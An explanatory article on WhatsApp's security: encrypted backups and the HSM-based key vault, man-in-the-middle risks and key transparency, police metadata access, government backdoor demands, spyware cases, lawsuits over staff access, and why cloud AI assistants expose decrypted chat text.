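WhatsApp announced encrypted backups in September 2021, but users have to turn them on. EFF's *How to*, a guide to WhatsApp reviewed in March 2026, recommends encrypted backups among other extra security settings and advises readers to ask their contacts to change their settings too.

WhatsApp's *Security of End-To-End Encrypted Backups* (2021) describes how the phone generates a random 256-bit key, encrypts the backup with it, and uploads the result to iCloud or Google Drive as before. The cloud company can't read the file. WhatsApp also recommends leaving its app out of the phone's general backup, which could otherwise upload a second copy of the chats without this protection.

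The backup key must survive the loss of the phone. Users can write it down as 64 digits, in which case no company holds any part of it. But anyone who loses both the phone and the paper loses the backup for good.

Most people would find a password easier to use than a random key, but passwords are much easier to guess. If a six-digit PIN alone unlocked the backup, anyone with a copy of the file could try all million possibilities on a computer. The system has to count attempts and block further guesses, but the people who run an ordinary server could reset its counter. WhatsApp therefore keeps the counter and an encrypted copy of the backup key in hardware security modules, which are specialised computers built to resist tampering. It calls these modules collectively the Backup Key Vault.

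The password never goes to the vault. Lewi, in *WhatsApp End-to-End Encrypted Backups*, explains the exchange that replaces it, which uses a protocol called OPAQUE. In simplified form, *r* is a random number that the phone picks for this exchange, *s* is a secret that the vault keeps for this user, and *H* is a function that turns the password into a suitable number:

```
phone sends:      a = H(password)^r
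vault returns:    b = a^s
phone computes:   b^(1/r) = H(password)^s
```

The phone's random number hides the password from the vault, which does not reveal its own secret to the phone. The phone derives another key from the final value and the password, encrypts the backup key with that key, and stores the encrypted copy in the vault.

When Ben gets a new phone, he enters his password and the phone repeats the exchange. The vault takes one attempt off his allowance before it replies, and restores the allowance only after the phone proves that he entered the right password. It then returns the encrypted backup key, which only the right password can unlock. After too many failures, the vault makes the key permanently inaccessible. WhatsApp's ordinary servers carry these messages but can't read them, and can detect only that Ben has a key in the vault. The vault has copies in five data centres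 and keeps working as long as any three are available.

In late 2025 WhatsApp added passkeys, so users don't have to remember a password or keep a 64-digit key. A passkey is a cryptographic credential that a phone or password manager stores and the user typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or screen lock. Meta's *The HSM-based Backup Key Vault* (2026) describes the vault as the infrastructure behind password-protected backups.

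Anyone who protects a WhatsApp backup with a password is therefore already relying on special hardware run by the provider. If someone could extract Ben's secret *s* and his encrypted backup key from the modules, they could guess his password as often as they liked. They would still need the backup file from the cloud company, but a short PIN would offer almost no protection. WhatsApp compares the vault to a bank's safe deposit boxes, which the bank's own employees can't open. The comparison is a good one, and WhatsApp's users, like the bank's customers, also have to take much about how the vault was built on trust.

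Some of that trust can be checked. WhatsApp's app has the vault's public key built in, so another server can't pose as the vault, but the key doesn't show whether Meta set up the modules properly. The security company NCC Group reviewed the system before its release, mostly by reading code. Its report, *WhatsApp End-to-End Encrypted Backups* (2021), lists several things the review did not cover, including the hardware maker's own implementation, the OPAQUE protocol and the code that encrypts the backups.

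In May 2026 Meta promised to publish evidence that it had deployed each new set of hardware security modules (HSMs) securely, along with steps that any user can follow to check it. New sets typically appear no more than once every few years, so outsiders will seldom have a new deployment to examine. For Messenger, Meta's other messaging app, the internet company Cloudflare also signs the vault's public keys and keeps a log of them. Lewi had already listed "Alternatives to HSMs?" under future work.

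## How users could notice a false key or a dishonest app

The proofs about the double ratchet and group chats assume that each phone starts with the other person's real identity key. But the phone gets that key from WhatsApp's server, so whoever runs the server could undo the protection without breaking any encryption.

### A false key in the middle

Suppose a dishonest operator runs the server. When Amina's phone asks for Ben's keys, the operator sends public keys it has just generated and keeps the matching private keys. The operator has signed the false prekey with the false identity key, so Amina's phone finds the signature valid. The operator then starts a second session with Ben, using another false key under Amina's name.

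Amina's message about her test now reaches the server encrypted with a key the operator holds. The operator decrypts and reads it, then encrypts it again for Ben and passes it on. Both phones have followed the Signal protocol correctly, and neither shows anything unusual. Cryptographers call this a man-in-the-middle attack. *If You Want to Encrypt It Really, Really Hardcore* (Fischer, Keil and colleagues, 2025) states that there is no public evidence that WhatsApp has ever tried it.

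### The code that few people compare

WhatsApp users can check for false keys manually by comparing a 60-digit security code, which each phone calculates from the two identity keys it has for a chat. If both phones have the real keys, they show the same code. In the attack above, Amina's and Ben's phones each combine their owner's real key with a different false one, so the codes don't match. Amina and Ben can read out the digits or scan a QR code from each other's screens. Typing the code into the chat doesn't help, because the operator could replace it on the way.

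Two users who have compared security codes have to do so again whenever one of them reinstalls the app or changes phones. WhatsApp can show a notice when a contact's key changes, but almost every notice has an innocent cause, such as a new phone.

In *Is that you, Alice?* (2017), Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues tested whether people could find and use such checks. They asked 36 pairs of friends to send a credit card number over WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger while making sure that nobody else could read it. The twelve pairs who got only a general warning about interception completed the check 14% of the time. Most made video calls or asked questions that only the real friend could answer. Those methods confirm the friend's identity but don't rule out someone intercepting the messages.

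The other 24 pairs learned that they needed to compare keys, but not how. Using WhatsApp, 79% of these pairs succeeded. Across the three apps, finding and completing the comparison took an average of 11 minutes.

People outside a laboratory have less reason to make these checks. *Sounds Good?* (2024), a paper on exchanging contacts in groups, concludes from earlier studies that they "almost never perform" them. Higher stakes help only to a limited extent. In *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?* (2024), Häring, Grohs and colleagues had 18 people play whistleblowers contacting journalists under an authoritarian government. The participants used a version of Signal with a red banner that led to the checks. Six still missed an interception, for reasons unrelated to the new kind of check that the study was testing.

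A few careful users can still protect the rest, as long as the operator can't tell who they are. According to *There is no WhatsApp 'backdoor'* (moxie0, 2017), WhatsApp designed its apps so that the server doesn't know who has compared security codes or turned on key-change notices. If the people in one chat out of a thousand compare codes, an operator who intercepts 5,000 chats at random has less than a 1% chance of missing all the chats where codes are compared. The chance is 99.9% if the operator intercepts only one chat. Security codes therefore discourage mass surveillance much more than an attack on one chosen person.

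### The 2017 dispute over re-sent messages

In January 2017 WhatsApp's handling of changed keys became front-page news. EFF explained the problem with an example in which Ben drops his phone in a lake while a message from Amina is waiting on the server. His new phone has a new key and can't open the message. Signal would leave it undelivered and ask Amina whether to send it again. WhatsApp had her phone encrypt the message with the new key and re-send it automatically. She would see a notice of the key change only if she had turned on those notices, and only after the message had been sent.

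Tobias Boelter, a graduate student, realised that even if Ben had lost nothing, the operator could pretend that he had, present a false key as his new one, and receive the message. Boelter blogged about this in April 2016. Two months later, in the mailing-list post *The downsides of no key verification* (2016), he reported that WhatsApp knew about the issue but wasn't actively working on a change.

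On 13 January 2017, the Guardian called the behaviour a backdoor. Boelter told the paper that WhatsApp could use it to give a government agency access to messages. WhatsApp told Fortune (2017) that the design did not give governments a way in.

The app's defenders answered that the danger was small. As moxie0 pointed out, WhatsApp would not re-send a message once the sender saw two ticks, the sign that it had arrived, so the attack seemed limited to a few messages in transit. Silicon Republic's *Backdoor found in WhatsApp encryption that allows snooping (updated)* quoted Boelter's reply that a dishonest server could deliver messages normally, hold back the receipts that produce the second tick, and later ask for the whole conversation again. Boelter was right that this would expose more than a few messages, but Amina might notice that Ben was answering messages that still lacked a second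 tick.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the app should wait for Amina's approval before re-sending. moxie0 argued that waiting would reveal to the server which users had turned on notices, and so whom it could safely attack. That is a good objection to an optional setting. If the app waited for every user's approval, the wait would not reveal who had turned on notices, but more messages would go undelivered.

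The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci and dozens of security experts asked the Guardian to retract the story. In an open letter, which GI-Radar reproduced, they warned that frightened users were switching to less secure services such as SMS. They also argued that people abandon apps that lose messages, so reliability helps keep users safe. EFF agreed that "backdoor" was the wrong word but still called the behaviour a vulnerability and asked WhatsApp to offer a stricter setting.

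The Guardian removed the word on the day of publication, according to iMediaEthics. In June its readers' editor, Paul Chadwick, found that the paper had been wrong and had not consulted a suitable range of experts, as Mayhew (2017) reported in *Guardian Readers' Editor says mistakes in WhatsApp security article...*. Boelter had found a real weakness, but it was a known choice to favour reliability, not a secret entrance.

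### A public record of everyone's keys

In April 2023 WhatsApp announced key transparency, a public, checkable directory of users' public keys. It automates much of the comparing of codes. The server has to commit to one directory for everyone, so a false key must either appear in the directory or conflict with it.

WhatsApp's *Key Transparency Overview* (2023) describes how the server queues new identity keys and regularly adds them to the directory. The server did this every five minutes in 2023 and every minute by 2025, according to Fischer and colleagues. Each new version of the directory is called an epoch.

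The directory is a tree of hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Suppose it has four users and the fingerprints of their entries are 12 for Ben, 27 for Carla, 35 for Deniz and 48 for Amina. To combine two neighbours, multiply the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. Ben and Carla give 3 × 12 + 7 × 27 = 225, whose last two digits are 25. Deniz and Amina give 41. Combining 25 and 41 gives 62, the root of the tree.

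```
                    62
              /            \
           25                41
         /    \            /    \
    Ben 12  Carla 27  Deniz 35  Amina 48
```

The root depends on every entry, but Amina's phone can check Ben's key without the whole directory. It works out 12 from the key it already has, and the server sends the two missing neighbours, 27 and 41. The phone combines 12 with 27 to get 25, then 25 with 41 to get 62, which matches the root.

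If the operator had given Amina a false key with the fingerprint 13, the same steps would have led to 71 instead of 62. With arithmetic this simple, the operator could cheat by sending 98 in place of Carla's 27, which brings the result back to 62. WhatsApp uses a real hash function, Blake3, and nobody has a practical way to find such substitutes for it. The proof also stays short as the directory grows. A balanced tree with four billion entries has 32 levels, so the phone needs only 32 neighbouring hashes, or about a kilobyte.

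When Ben gets a new phone, his new key changes the root. If the fingerprint of his entry becomes 90, the root of the next epoch is 64. In the small tree, the new entry replaces the old one, but WhatsApp adds a new numbered version and keeps at least the hash of the old one. It also publishes a proof that each epoch only adds to the one before. *Public Report* (Bakos Lang, 2023) describes a two-week review of the directory's open-source code by three NCC Group consultants.

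### Who has to be watching

These proofs would be worthless if the operator could build one tree for Amina, containing a false key for Ben, and another for everyone else. Amina's phone would still find a valid path to a root that WhatsApp had signed, so an outsider has to make sure that there is only one tree.

Meunier and Galicer explain in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* that Cloudflare, which took on this job, signs only one root for each epoch and separately checks that the new tree is a valid continuation of the last. The company receives hashes instead of phone numbers and keys. Anyone can also check the published proofs, which WhatsApp stores so that nobody can change or delete them for five years.

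Cloudflare can't tell whether a key really belongs to Ben. If the operator puts a false key for him in the directory that everyone sees, the tree is still valid. Ben's phone can detect the false key because it has his real one, so each check a user starts covers both the user's own key and the contact's. Amina and Ben can rule out an attack at that moment only if both run the check.

| What the operator does | Who can notice |
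|---|---|
| Gives Amina a false key that isn't in the directory | Amina, if she runs the check |
| Shows Amina a separate directory | Cloudflare, which signs one root per epoch |
| Puts a false key for Ben in everyone's directory | Ben, if he runs the check, or a contact who has his real key |
| Restores Ben's real key before anyone checks | Nobody who uses only this check |
| Rewrites earlier epochs | Cloudflare or any other auditor |

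The app could close the gap in the fourth row by letting Ben look through all the keys the directory has ever listed for him. WhatsApp planned such a feature in 2023, but Fischer and colleagues found in 2025 that it was still missing. They also found that users had to open a contact's encryption page to start a check, and that only the Android app offered these checks. A failed check doesn't prove an attack. When a check fails, the app asks users to compare codes by hand.

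By the time Ben's phone detects a false key, the operator may already have read his messages. Key transparency detects attacks without preventing them, so it works mainly as a deterrent.

The check did little to reassure the 16 WhatsApp users in Germany whom Fischer and colleagues interviewed. Afterwards, some felt a little safer and others suspected that the animation did nothing. A few felt less safe, including one who took it to mean that earlier messages had not been encrypted. The researchers see more promise in checks that run without the user. Signal has partly adopted this approach in a similar system, which Yen (2026) announced in August 2026 in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*. Users still tap a button to check a contact, but the contact's app performs its part continually.

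In *DKVE*, Song and Kwon (2026) propose that friends' phones also compare keys. If Carla already has Ben's key, Amina's phone could compare its copy with Carla's without revealing that the key is Ben's. In simulations based on real social networks, the method detected about 97% of false keys where people had fairly close ties. It works less well in looser networks, and some users first have to verify keys in another way, so it would supplement a public directory rather than replace it.

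### Trusting the app that does the checking

The WhatsApp app calculates the security codes, checks the proofs and displays the results. A dishonest app could show a green tick next to a false key, or encrypt messages correctly but send the provider a second copy of each one. WhatsApp doesn't publish the app's source code, and it can change the app with an update. DW's *Security flaw leaves WhatsApp open to snooping* reported Boelter's 2016 warning that the FBI might one day ask WhatsApp for a version that sent it decrypted messages.

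Closed code is harder to study, but outsiders can still analyze a released app. They can translate its machine code into a more readable form, follow a message from the keyboard to the network, and see which keys the app uses. The heise testers in 2015 and later Albrecht and colleagues found weaknesses without WhatsApp's source code. WhatsApp would therefore risk discovery if it put a crude backdoor in a widely used release.

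A subtle backdoor would be much harder to find. The app could send an extra copy of a message through its normal encrypted connection to the server, and someone watching the network could not recognise it. Researchers would have to find the code that made the copy, and that code might never run on their phones if it stayed off until the server activated it for one account. They can't inspect every line of a large app, so failing to find a backdoor doesn't prove that none exists. One inspection therefore can't settle lawsuits alleging that Meta can read messages.

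Researchers also need to know that other people are running the version they examined. Since 2022, a browser extension called Code Verify has helped with this for WhatsApp's web version by comparing a hash of the code running in the browser with one that Cloudflare holds, so a user can detect a specially altered copy. Meta later took a similar approach with its AI servers, using a public log for their software.

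Code Verify doesn't cover the phone apps, and matching hashes show only that people have the same code, not that the code is honest. Researchers also have new code to inspect after each update. Users can't keep using a version that experts have already examined, because WhatsApp eventually stops old versions from connecting.

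## What the encryption has stopped, and what it has not

### What WhatsApp can hand over

Police who bring WhatsApp a valid legal order can get records about a user's messages but not the messages themselves. An FBI document from January 2021 describes what investigators in the United States can get. According to Android Authority, investigators with a subpoena get only basic subscriber records. With a search warrant, they also get the contacts in the target's address book and the WhatsApp users who have the target in theirs.

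An order called a pen register comes closer to live surveillance. Under it, WhatsApp sends the FBI the source and destination of the target's messages every 15 minutes, without the content. To get a pen register, an American official only has to certify that the information is relevant to an investigation, whereas a search warrant requires probable cause.

In 2018, the FBI obtained a pen register on the phone of Natalie Edwards, a US Treasury official who was leaking reports of suspicious bank transfers to a journalist. Within about six hours, investigators saw her phone and the journalist's exchange some 70 messages in 20 minutes, shortly after midnight on the day after a new article came out. The order did not let them read the messages, but the timing was strong evidence that Edwards was the source. She later pleaded guilty and received a six-month prison sentence.

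The Jerusalem Post reported that Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, called such disclosures "devastating to a reporter communicating with a confidential source". WhatsApp replied that the FBI document showed that police don't need to break end-to-end encryption to investigate crimes. This is a fair defence of the encryption, but in making it WhatsApp also admitted how much the metadata reveals.

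Activist Checklist's *WhatsApp Security Checklist*, a guide for political organisers, adds the names and members of a user's groups to what WhatsApp can hand over to police. It also warns that WhatsApp keeps any contact list it has received, even if the user later withdraws the app's permission to see it. EFF notes that since 2016 WhatsApp has also shared metadata with its parent company: phone numbers, device identifiers, IP addresses and logs of how often people use the app.

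A messenger can keep much less data. For Signal, the same FBI document lists only the time a user registered and the date they last connected. A review on the website of NSICOP, a Canadian committee of parliamentarians that oversees security agencies, found that WhatsApp, Signal, Telegram and Viber mostly don't store message content. Investigators who want to read WhatsApp chats therefore look for a phone, or for a backup that Apple or Google can open.

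### Courts that demanded the messages anyway

Brazilian judges blocked WhatsApp three times in 2015 and 2016 because it had not produced data for criminal investigations. The app had about 100 million users in the country. The first block, in December 2015, was meant to last 48 hours, but a higher court ended it after about 12. In March 2016 police arrested Facebook's vice-president for Latin America and held him overnight. In May a judge ordered a 72-hour block, which lasted about a day. The Supreme Court lifted the third block, in July, within hours.

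By the time of the May and July blocks, WhatsApp had completed its encryption and no longer had keys to the chats. A judge could punish the company and cut off its users, but could not recover a message by doing either. In May 2020, two Supreme Court justices voted against letting judges block the app over its encryption. A third then asked for more time to consider the case.

India has made a narrower demand in rules from 2021, which require large messaging services to identify the first person who sent a particular message if a court or the government orders it. WhatsApp sued, arguing that it can't know in advance which message an official will ask about, so it would have to keep a traceable record of every message. In April 2024 its lawyer told the Delhi High Court that WhatsApp would leave India if it had to break its encryption.

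Other governments prefer to move people to a service they control. In February 2026 Feisty Duck, the publisher of Ristić's newsletter, reported that Russia had banned or restricted many messengers while promoting Max, a state-developed app. WhatsApp's encryption can't protect conversations that people have had to move to another app.

### The British order to Apple

A warrant for old messages fails if the company has no key, but a government can also order a company to build a product whose messages the company can decrypt. In Britain, the Home Secretary does this in secret by issuing a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. FIPR's *Explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) points out that companies are not allowed to reveal that they have received a notice, even to the US Congress. WhatsApp's users would therefore probably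 not know if it had received one.

The Home Office served the best-known notice on Apple in January 2025, and the Washington Post revealed it on 7 February after a leak. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud storage. According to The Record, this setting generates and keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple can't open their data even when it receives a lawful request. The notice required Apple to keep the ability to open that data.

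Apple refused to build the access and withdrew the setting from new users in Britain later that month. Existing users got some time to turn it off, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Apple also complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance powers. The Home Secretary wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. In April 2025 the tribunal rejected the argument that publishing the case's bare details would harm national security, as 11KBW's *Julian Milford KC and Raphael Hogarth act for Apple* (2025) reported.

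The demand turned out to be broader than the first reports suggested. According to Computer Weekly, a tribunal document setting out "assumed facts" described an order covering all the data that customers anywhere in the world store on iCloud, with or without Advanced Data Protection. WhatsApp asked to intervene in Apple's case, but Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the tribunal refused in July 2025.

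On 19 August 2025 the US government said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Home Office later issued a new one, as Computer Weekly reported in *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. The newer demand covers only British users, according to Malwarebytes' *Apple battles it out again with the UK over encrypted iCloud access* (2026). On 4 August 2026 Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group with its own case against these orders, announced that the tribunal had notified it of a second complaint from Apple.

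British users had lost Apple's Advanced Data Protection before any court decided whether the order was lawful. Without it, Apple can open an iCloud backup that contains WhatsApp chats, unless the user has turned on WhatsApp's own backup encryption.

### Why governments want access, and what cryptographers reply

Police have long been able to search a house or tap a telephone with a warrant, and governments argue that no private company should be able to create a space that a warrant can't reach. In the Cryptography Engineering blog post *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise*, the cryptographer Matthew Green recalls a 2019 open letter in which the US attorney general and ministers from other countries urged Facebook not to extend its encryption without a means of lawful access. Their main example was child abuse. Facebook had sent 16.8 million reports to the American clearing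 house for child abuse material in 2018, and the letter cited an estimate that encryption would eliminate 70% of those reports.

American states have also gone to court over child safety. *The Next Saga in the End-to-End Encryption Debate* (Raghavan, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which New Mexico accused Meta of marketing its apps, including WhatsApp, as safe while they exposed children to sexual exploitation. In March 2026, a jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about safety.

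Cryptographers usually reply with *Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 paper by fifteen specialists in cryptography and computer security. It argues that a spare key for the police would be a target for every hostile intelligence service. Such a key would also conflict with forward secrecy, since a phone that erases its keys after each message leaves nothing for investigators to use later. A company that opened messages for one government would also have trouble refusing others.

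The first of these warnings has since come true for telephones. In 2024, hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into American phone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. That December, the US cybersecurity agency advised senior officials to use end-to-end encrypted messengers. A few years earlier, the country's attorney general had asked Facebook to delay expanding its use of such encryption.

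In 2018, two officials from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, tried to answer the objection to spare keys by proposing that a provider silently add an investigator to a chat as an extra participant. The encryption would remain intact and nobody would need to store a master key. WhatsApp's server already controls who is in a group, so much of the necessary software already exists. But the app would have to hide the investigator from the other members, and users could no longer trust its member lists or security notices. The damage would be narrower than with a master key, though it would undermine the few signs that help people notice an intruder.

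### Spyware reads what the user reads

Spyware avoids the encryption by taking over a phone, where the app has to show messages in plaintext. In May 2019 WhatsApp discovered that NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, had been exploiting a flaw in the app's calling feature. NSO's program, Pegasus, could infect a phone through a call that nobody answered. The attackers targeted about 1,400 users, including journalists and human rights activists. Once on a phone, Pegasus could copy messages, read other files and turn on the microphone.

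WhatsApp fixed the flaw and sued NSO. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in May 2025. That October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the award to $4.4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users again. WhatsApp returned to court in June 2026, saying that NSO had broken the ban with attacks that tried to trick particular people.

On 16 October 2026, Hamilton denied WhatsApp's request to hold NSO in contempt (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp relied on one Meta investigator, who had linked 23 new accounts to NSO by their technical characteristics and behaviour. The company would not explain exactly how, because it feared teaching spyware makers to avoid detection. The judge found that it had taken "a calculated risk". She ruled only that WhatsApp had failed to prove that NSO had violated the order, not that NSO had obeyed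 it. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, warned that demanding such disclosures would let the whole industry escape punishment.

At the end of January 2025 WhatsApp announced that it had stopped a campaign against about 90 journalists and activists that used Graphite, a program from a second spyware company, Paragon Solutions of Israel. The attack used a different method, a PDF file that the victims didn't have to open. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that investigates spyware, then found traces of Graphite on several victims' phones. An Italian parliamentary committee confirmed in June that the country's intelligence services had used Graphite on two men who worked for a migrant rescue group. The committee found no evidence that the services had used it on an Italian newspaper editor whom WhatsApp had also warned.

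Pegasus and Graphite relied on flaws in software on the phone, not in the Signal protocol. The double ratchet can't restore secrecy while the spyware stays on the phone. A software update can fix the flaw, but the attacker keeps whatever the spyware has already copied.

Encryption reduced the scale of the spying. WhatsApp had roughly 1.5 billion users in 2019, so the NSO campaign targeted about one in a million. Even if WhatsApp detected only a small share of the attacks, targeting individuals is a different kind of surveillance from copying everyone's plaintext off a server. The smaller scale is little comfort to the people targeted, who tend to have the most to lose.

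### 3.5 billion accounts without a single message

In November 2025 Gabriel Gegenhuber and colleagues at the University of Vienna and SBA Research published *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, a census of the app's users. WhatsApp checks which numbers in a person's address book have accounts, so that people can find their friends. The researchers used this feature to check billions of numbers, at more than 100 million an hour, and WhatsApp didn't stop them. They found 3.5 billion active accounts.

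For each account, they could also get the public keys, some technical timestamps and, if the user had left them open to everyone, the profile photo and short "about" text. About 57% of the accounts had a public photo. A stranger with such a collection could use a person's face to look for their phone number. The collection included more than two million accounts in China, where WhatsApp is banned and merely having the app could draw police attention.

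None of this broke the encryption. WhatsApp has to give out public keys so that strangers can start a chat, and the encryption protects messages, not profile photos. The weakness was the number of queries the server would answer. Meta set stricter limits in October 2025, after the researchers had reported the problem, and said it had found no sign that criminals had used the method. But researchers had been warning about this kind of collection since at least 2017, and the new limits do not erase any data copied before then.

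The census found that some accounts shared public keys that should have been unique, probably because of faulty or unofficial apps. Anyone with the private half of a shared key could impersonate the other accounts that use it, so the protocol's strength depends on each app generating its keys properly.

### The former security manager's lawsuit

In September 2025 Attaullah Baig, who says he was WhatsApp's head of security, sued Meta, alleging that it fired him in retaliation for his warnings. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reported that he lost his job in February, less than two months after telling Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that he had gone to the US financial regulator. Meta said it fired him for poor performance, and it disputes his account.

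Baig alleges in his complaint that about 1,500 engineers could get at user data such as contact details and IP addresses without adequate checks or records, but he doesn't allege that they could read chats. According to Schneier on Security's *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security*, he also claims that attackers took over roughly 100,000 accounts a day in 2022, and that by 2024 as many as 400,000 users a day were losing access to their accounts.

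Such a takeover doesn't require breaking the encryption. The thief typically persuades a user to reveal a registration code, then sets up the account on another phone. That phone generates new identity keys, so it can receive new messages but can't decrypt earlier ones that were recorded. Contacts who have turned on key-change notices might spot the switch. If Baig's numbers are even roughly right, takeovers affect far more people than spyware does.

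No court has tested the numbers. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the former WhatsApp security head's suit but let him try again. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) explains that he had not adequately alleged that he reported fraud or violations of the regulator's rules, as the whistleblower law he relied on requires. The ruling concerned the reach of that law and did not decide whether WhatsApp had been careless. In October Meta asked for a permanent dismissal of the fourth version of his complaint, arguing that he still hadn't shown that the managers responsible knew of the reports the law protects, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*.

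### The claim that Meta can read everything

A much larger accusation appeared in January 2026. Bloomberg's *US Has Investigated Claims WhatsApp Chats Aren’t Private* (2026) reported that former contractors had told US Commerce Department investigators that they and some Meta staff had "unfettered" access to WhatsApp messages. The same month, users from five countries sued Meta in San Francisco. Citing unnamed whistleblowers, they alleged that an employee could pull up anyone's messages by user number just by sending an engineer a request. The Next Web's *Meta wins dismissal of WhatsApp privacy suit as judge questions whistleblower detail* adds the claim that this access covered all messages since the account was created and required no decryption.

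Meta calls the allegations categorically false. It says it sees message content only in circumstances it discloses, such as when someone reports another user and the app sends Meta the last few messages.

The Commerce Department closed its investigation in April. Bloomberg's *US Ends Investigation Into Claims WhatsApp Chats Aren't Private* (2026) reported that the investigator had recently shared his conclusions so far with other agencies. One of Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials had ordered the closure. The closure is therefore weak evidence for or against his claims. His message to the other agencies was not a formal accusation, and Bloomberg said it had not confirmed his claims.

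In May the Texas attorney general filed the lawsuit over WhatsApp's advertising. The state alleges that the company has access to "virtually all" private communications on the app, according to Reuters' *Texas sues Meta, WhatsApp over encryption privacy claims* (2026). It also accuses Zuckerberg of lying to the US Senate about this in 2018, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, WhatsApp Sued by Texas Over Secure Message Protections* (2026). Meta denies these claims as well.

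Judge Rita Lin dismissed the San Francisco case on 23 July 2026 because the complaint did not give facts about how the plaintiffs' whistleblowers knew what they claimed to know. She wrote that the plaintiffs did not have to name the whistleblowers. She also refused Meta's request to penalise the plaintiffs' lawyers. Courthouse News' *WhatsApp dodges lawsuit over message privacy* quotes her finding that Meta's evidence did not "conclusively preclude the possibility" that the allegations were true. No court has examined how WhatsApp's systems work.

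The plaintiffs filed a new version of their suit on 4 August, with allegations from a former Meta contractor. Meta replied that the new version still failed to show any access to encrypted messages, according to MLex's *Meta says US WhatsApp privacy suit still fails to show access* (2026). Levine reports in *WhatsApp Encryption Lawsuits Against Meta* (2026) that both sides had finished their written arguments by 22 September and that the judge had not ruled as of 26 September. A separate case for American users went to private arbitration in July because WhatsApp's terms of service require it.

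The technical evidence is against the plaintiffs' broadest claim. Green argues that if Meta could read nearly every message sent since 2016, the app would have to send the company either the text or the keys, and the evidence would almost certainly be in the many old versions that researchers can still download. Otherwise, the server would have to give false keys to billions of people for a decade without anyone noticing a wrong security code. Green discloses that he did two weeks of paid work for Facebook in 2016, but his argument doesn't depend on trusting the company. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, reasons the same way, and told TechSpot that Meta would never give contractors such a valuable intelligence tool.

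The contractors may nonetheless have seen real messages. According to one of the lawsuits, the consulting company Accenture hired some of them to review flagged content, and users who report a chat do send part of it to WhatsApp. That would explain how a contractor saw private messages, but not a tool that opens any account on request. Nobody has publicly produced such a tool, a record of its use or the code that would supply it with messages. A backdoor aimed at a few people would still be hard to rule out.

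The table sets out how far the encryption protects users against each adversary.

| Adversary | Content protected? | Metadata protected? | Remaining route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police with a legal order | Yes, on WhatsApp's servers | No | A seized phone or a readable backup |
| Government that demands a redesign | Only while the design stays the same | No | A weakened app or a withdrawn feature |
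| Spyware operator | No, once the phone is infected | No | An unpatched flaw in the app or phone |
| Mass collector of accounts | Yes | Partly, through limits on lookups | Public profiles and slower collection |
| Account thief | Earlier messages only | Partly | Tricking the user out of a code |
| WhatsApp or Meta staff | Yes by design, though lawsuits dispute it | No, for staff with access | Reported chats or a dishonest app update |

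## Why an AI assistant is a new reader in the conversation

A WhatsApp server can deliver Amina's message to Ben without reading it. The server needs only an address and somewhere to store the scrambled data until his phone comes online. An AI model, however, has to work on the words themselves. It breaks the text into short pieces, turns each piece into numbers, and combines these with billions of stored values, called parameters, to produce an answer one piece at a time. This process, called inference, gives a useful answer only if the numbers represent what people wrote.

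Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, explain why it would be useless for a company to feed a model the encrypted messages that its servers already carry. Encryption is secure only if an outsider who has the ciphertext can't guess anything about the text, apart from its length, noticeably better than by chance. That includes anything from the first letter of a message to what a group has decided. A summary contains such facts, so a model that could summarise ciphertext would have broken the encryption.

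Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer, but Knodel and colleagues judged it far too slow for a chatbot in 2025. In practice, one of the phones in the conversation has to supply the plaintext. The phone can encrypt the text on its way to the model, but the text has to be decrypted where the model runs. Amina's messages have no new reader if the model runs on her phone, but if it runs on an ordinary company server, the company can read them, as WhatsApp could until 2016.

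### A summary of the patients' group

Suppose Carla belongs to the same patients' group as Amina. She comes back from a weekend away to 60 unread messages from twelve people, including Amina's news about her test, and asks an ordinary cloud assistant for a summary.

1. Carla's phone has already decrypted the 60 messages. She pastes them into the assistant, or an app with a built-in assistant collects them for her.
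2. The phone adds her instruction and sends the request to the assistant's provider, using transport-layer encryption.
3. The provider's server decrypts the request, because the model needs the words. The messages are now plaintext in the server's memory.
4. The model produces the summary, which is also plaintext.
5. The server encrypts the summary and sends it to Carla. It may also save her request and the answer, along with the time, her language and the type of phone she uses.

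The Signal protocol has worked correctly throughout, yet its forward secrecy doesn't protect the copy of those 60 messages in the provider's log. The phones have erased the keys, but anyone who gets into the log can read the text without them. The twelve people who wrote the messages may never learn that a company has a copy.

Providers can keep such logs to let Carla continue the conversation later, personalise the answers she gets, study how people use the assistant, and train the next model. WhatsApp's own summary feature avoids this logging by using Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI features inside trusted execution environments.

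### Chats that users had deleted

A court can order a provider to keep whatever the provider can read. In late 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Other news organisations joined in, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their articles.

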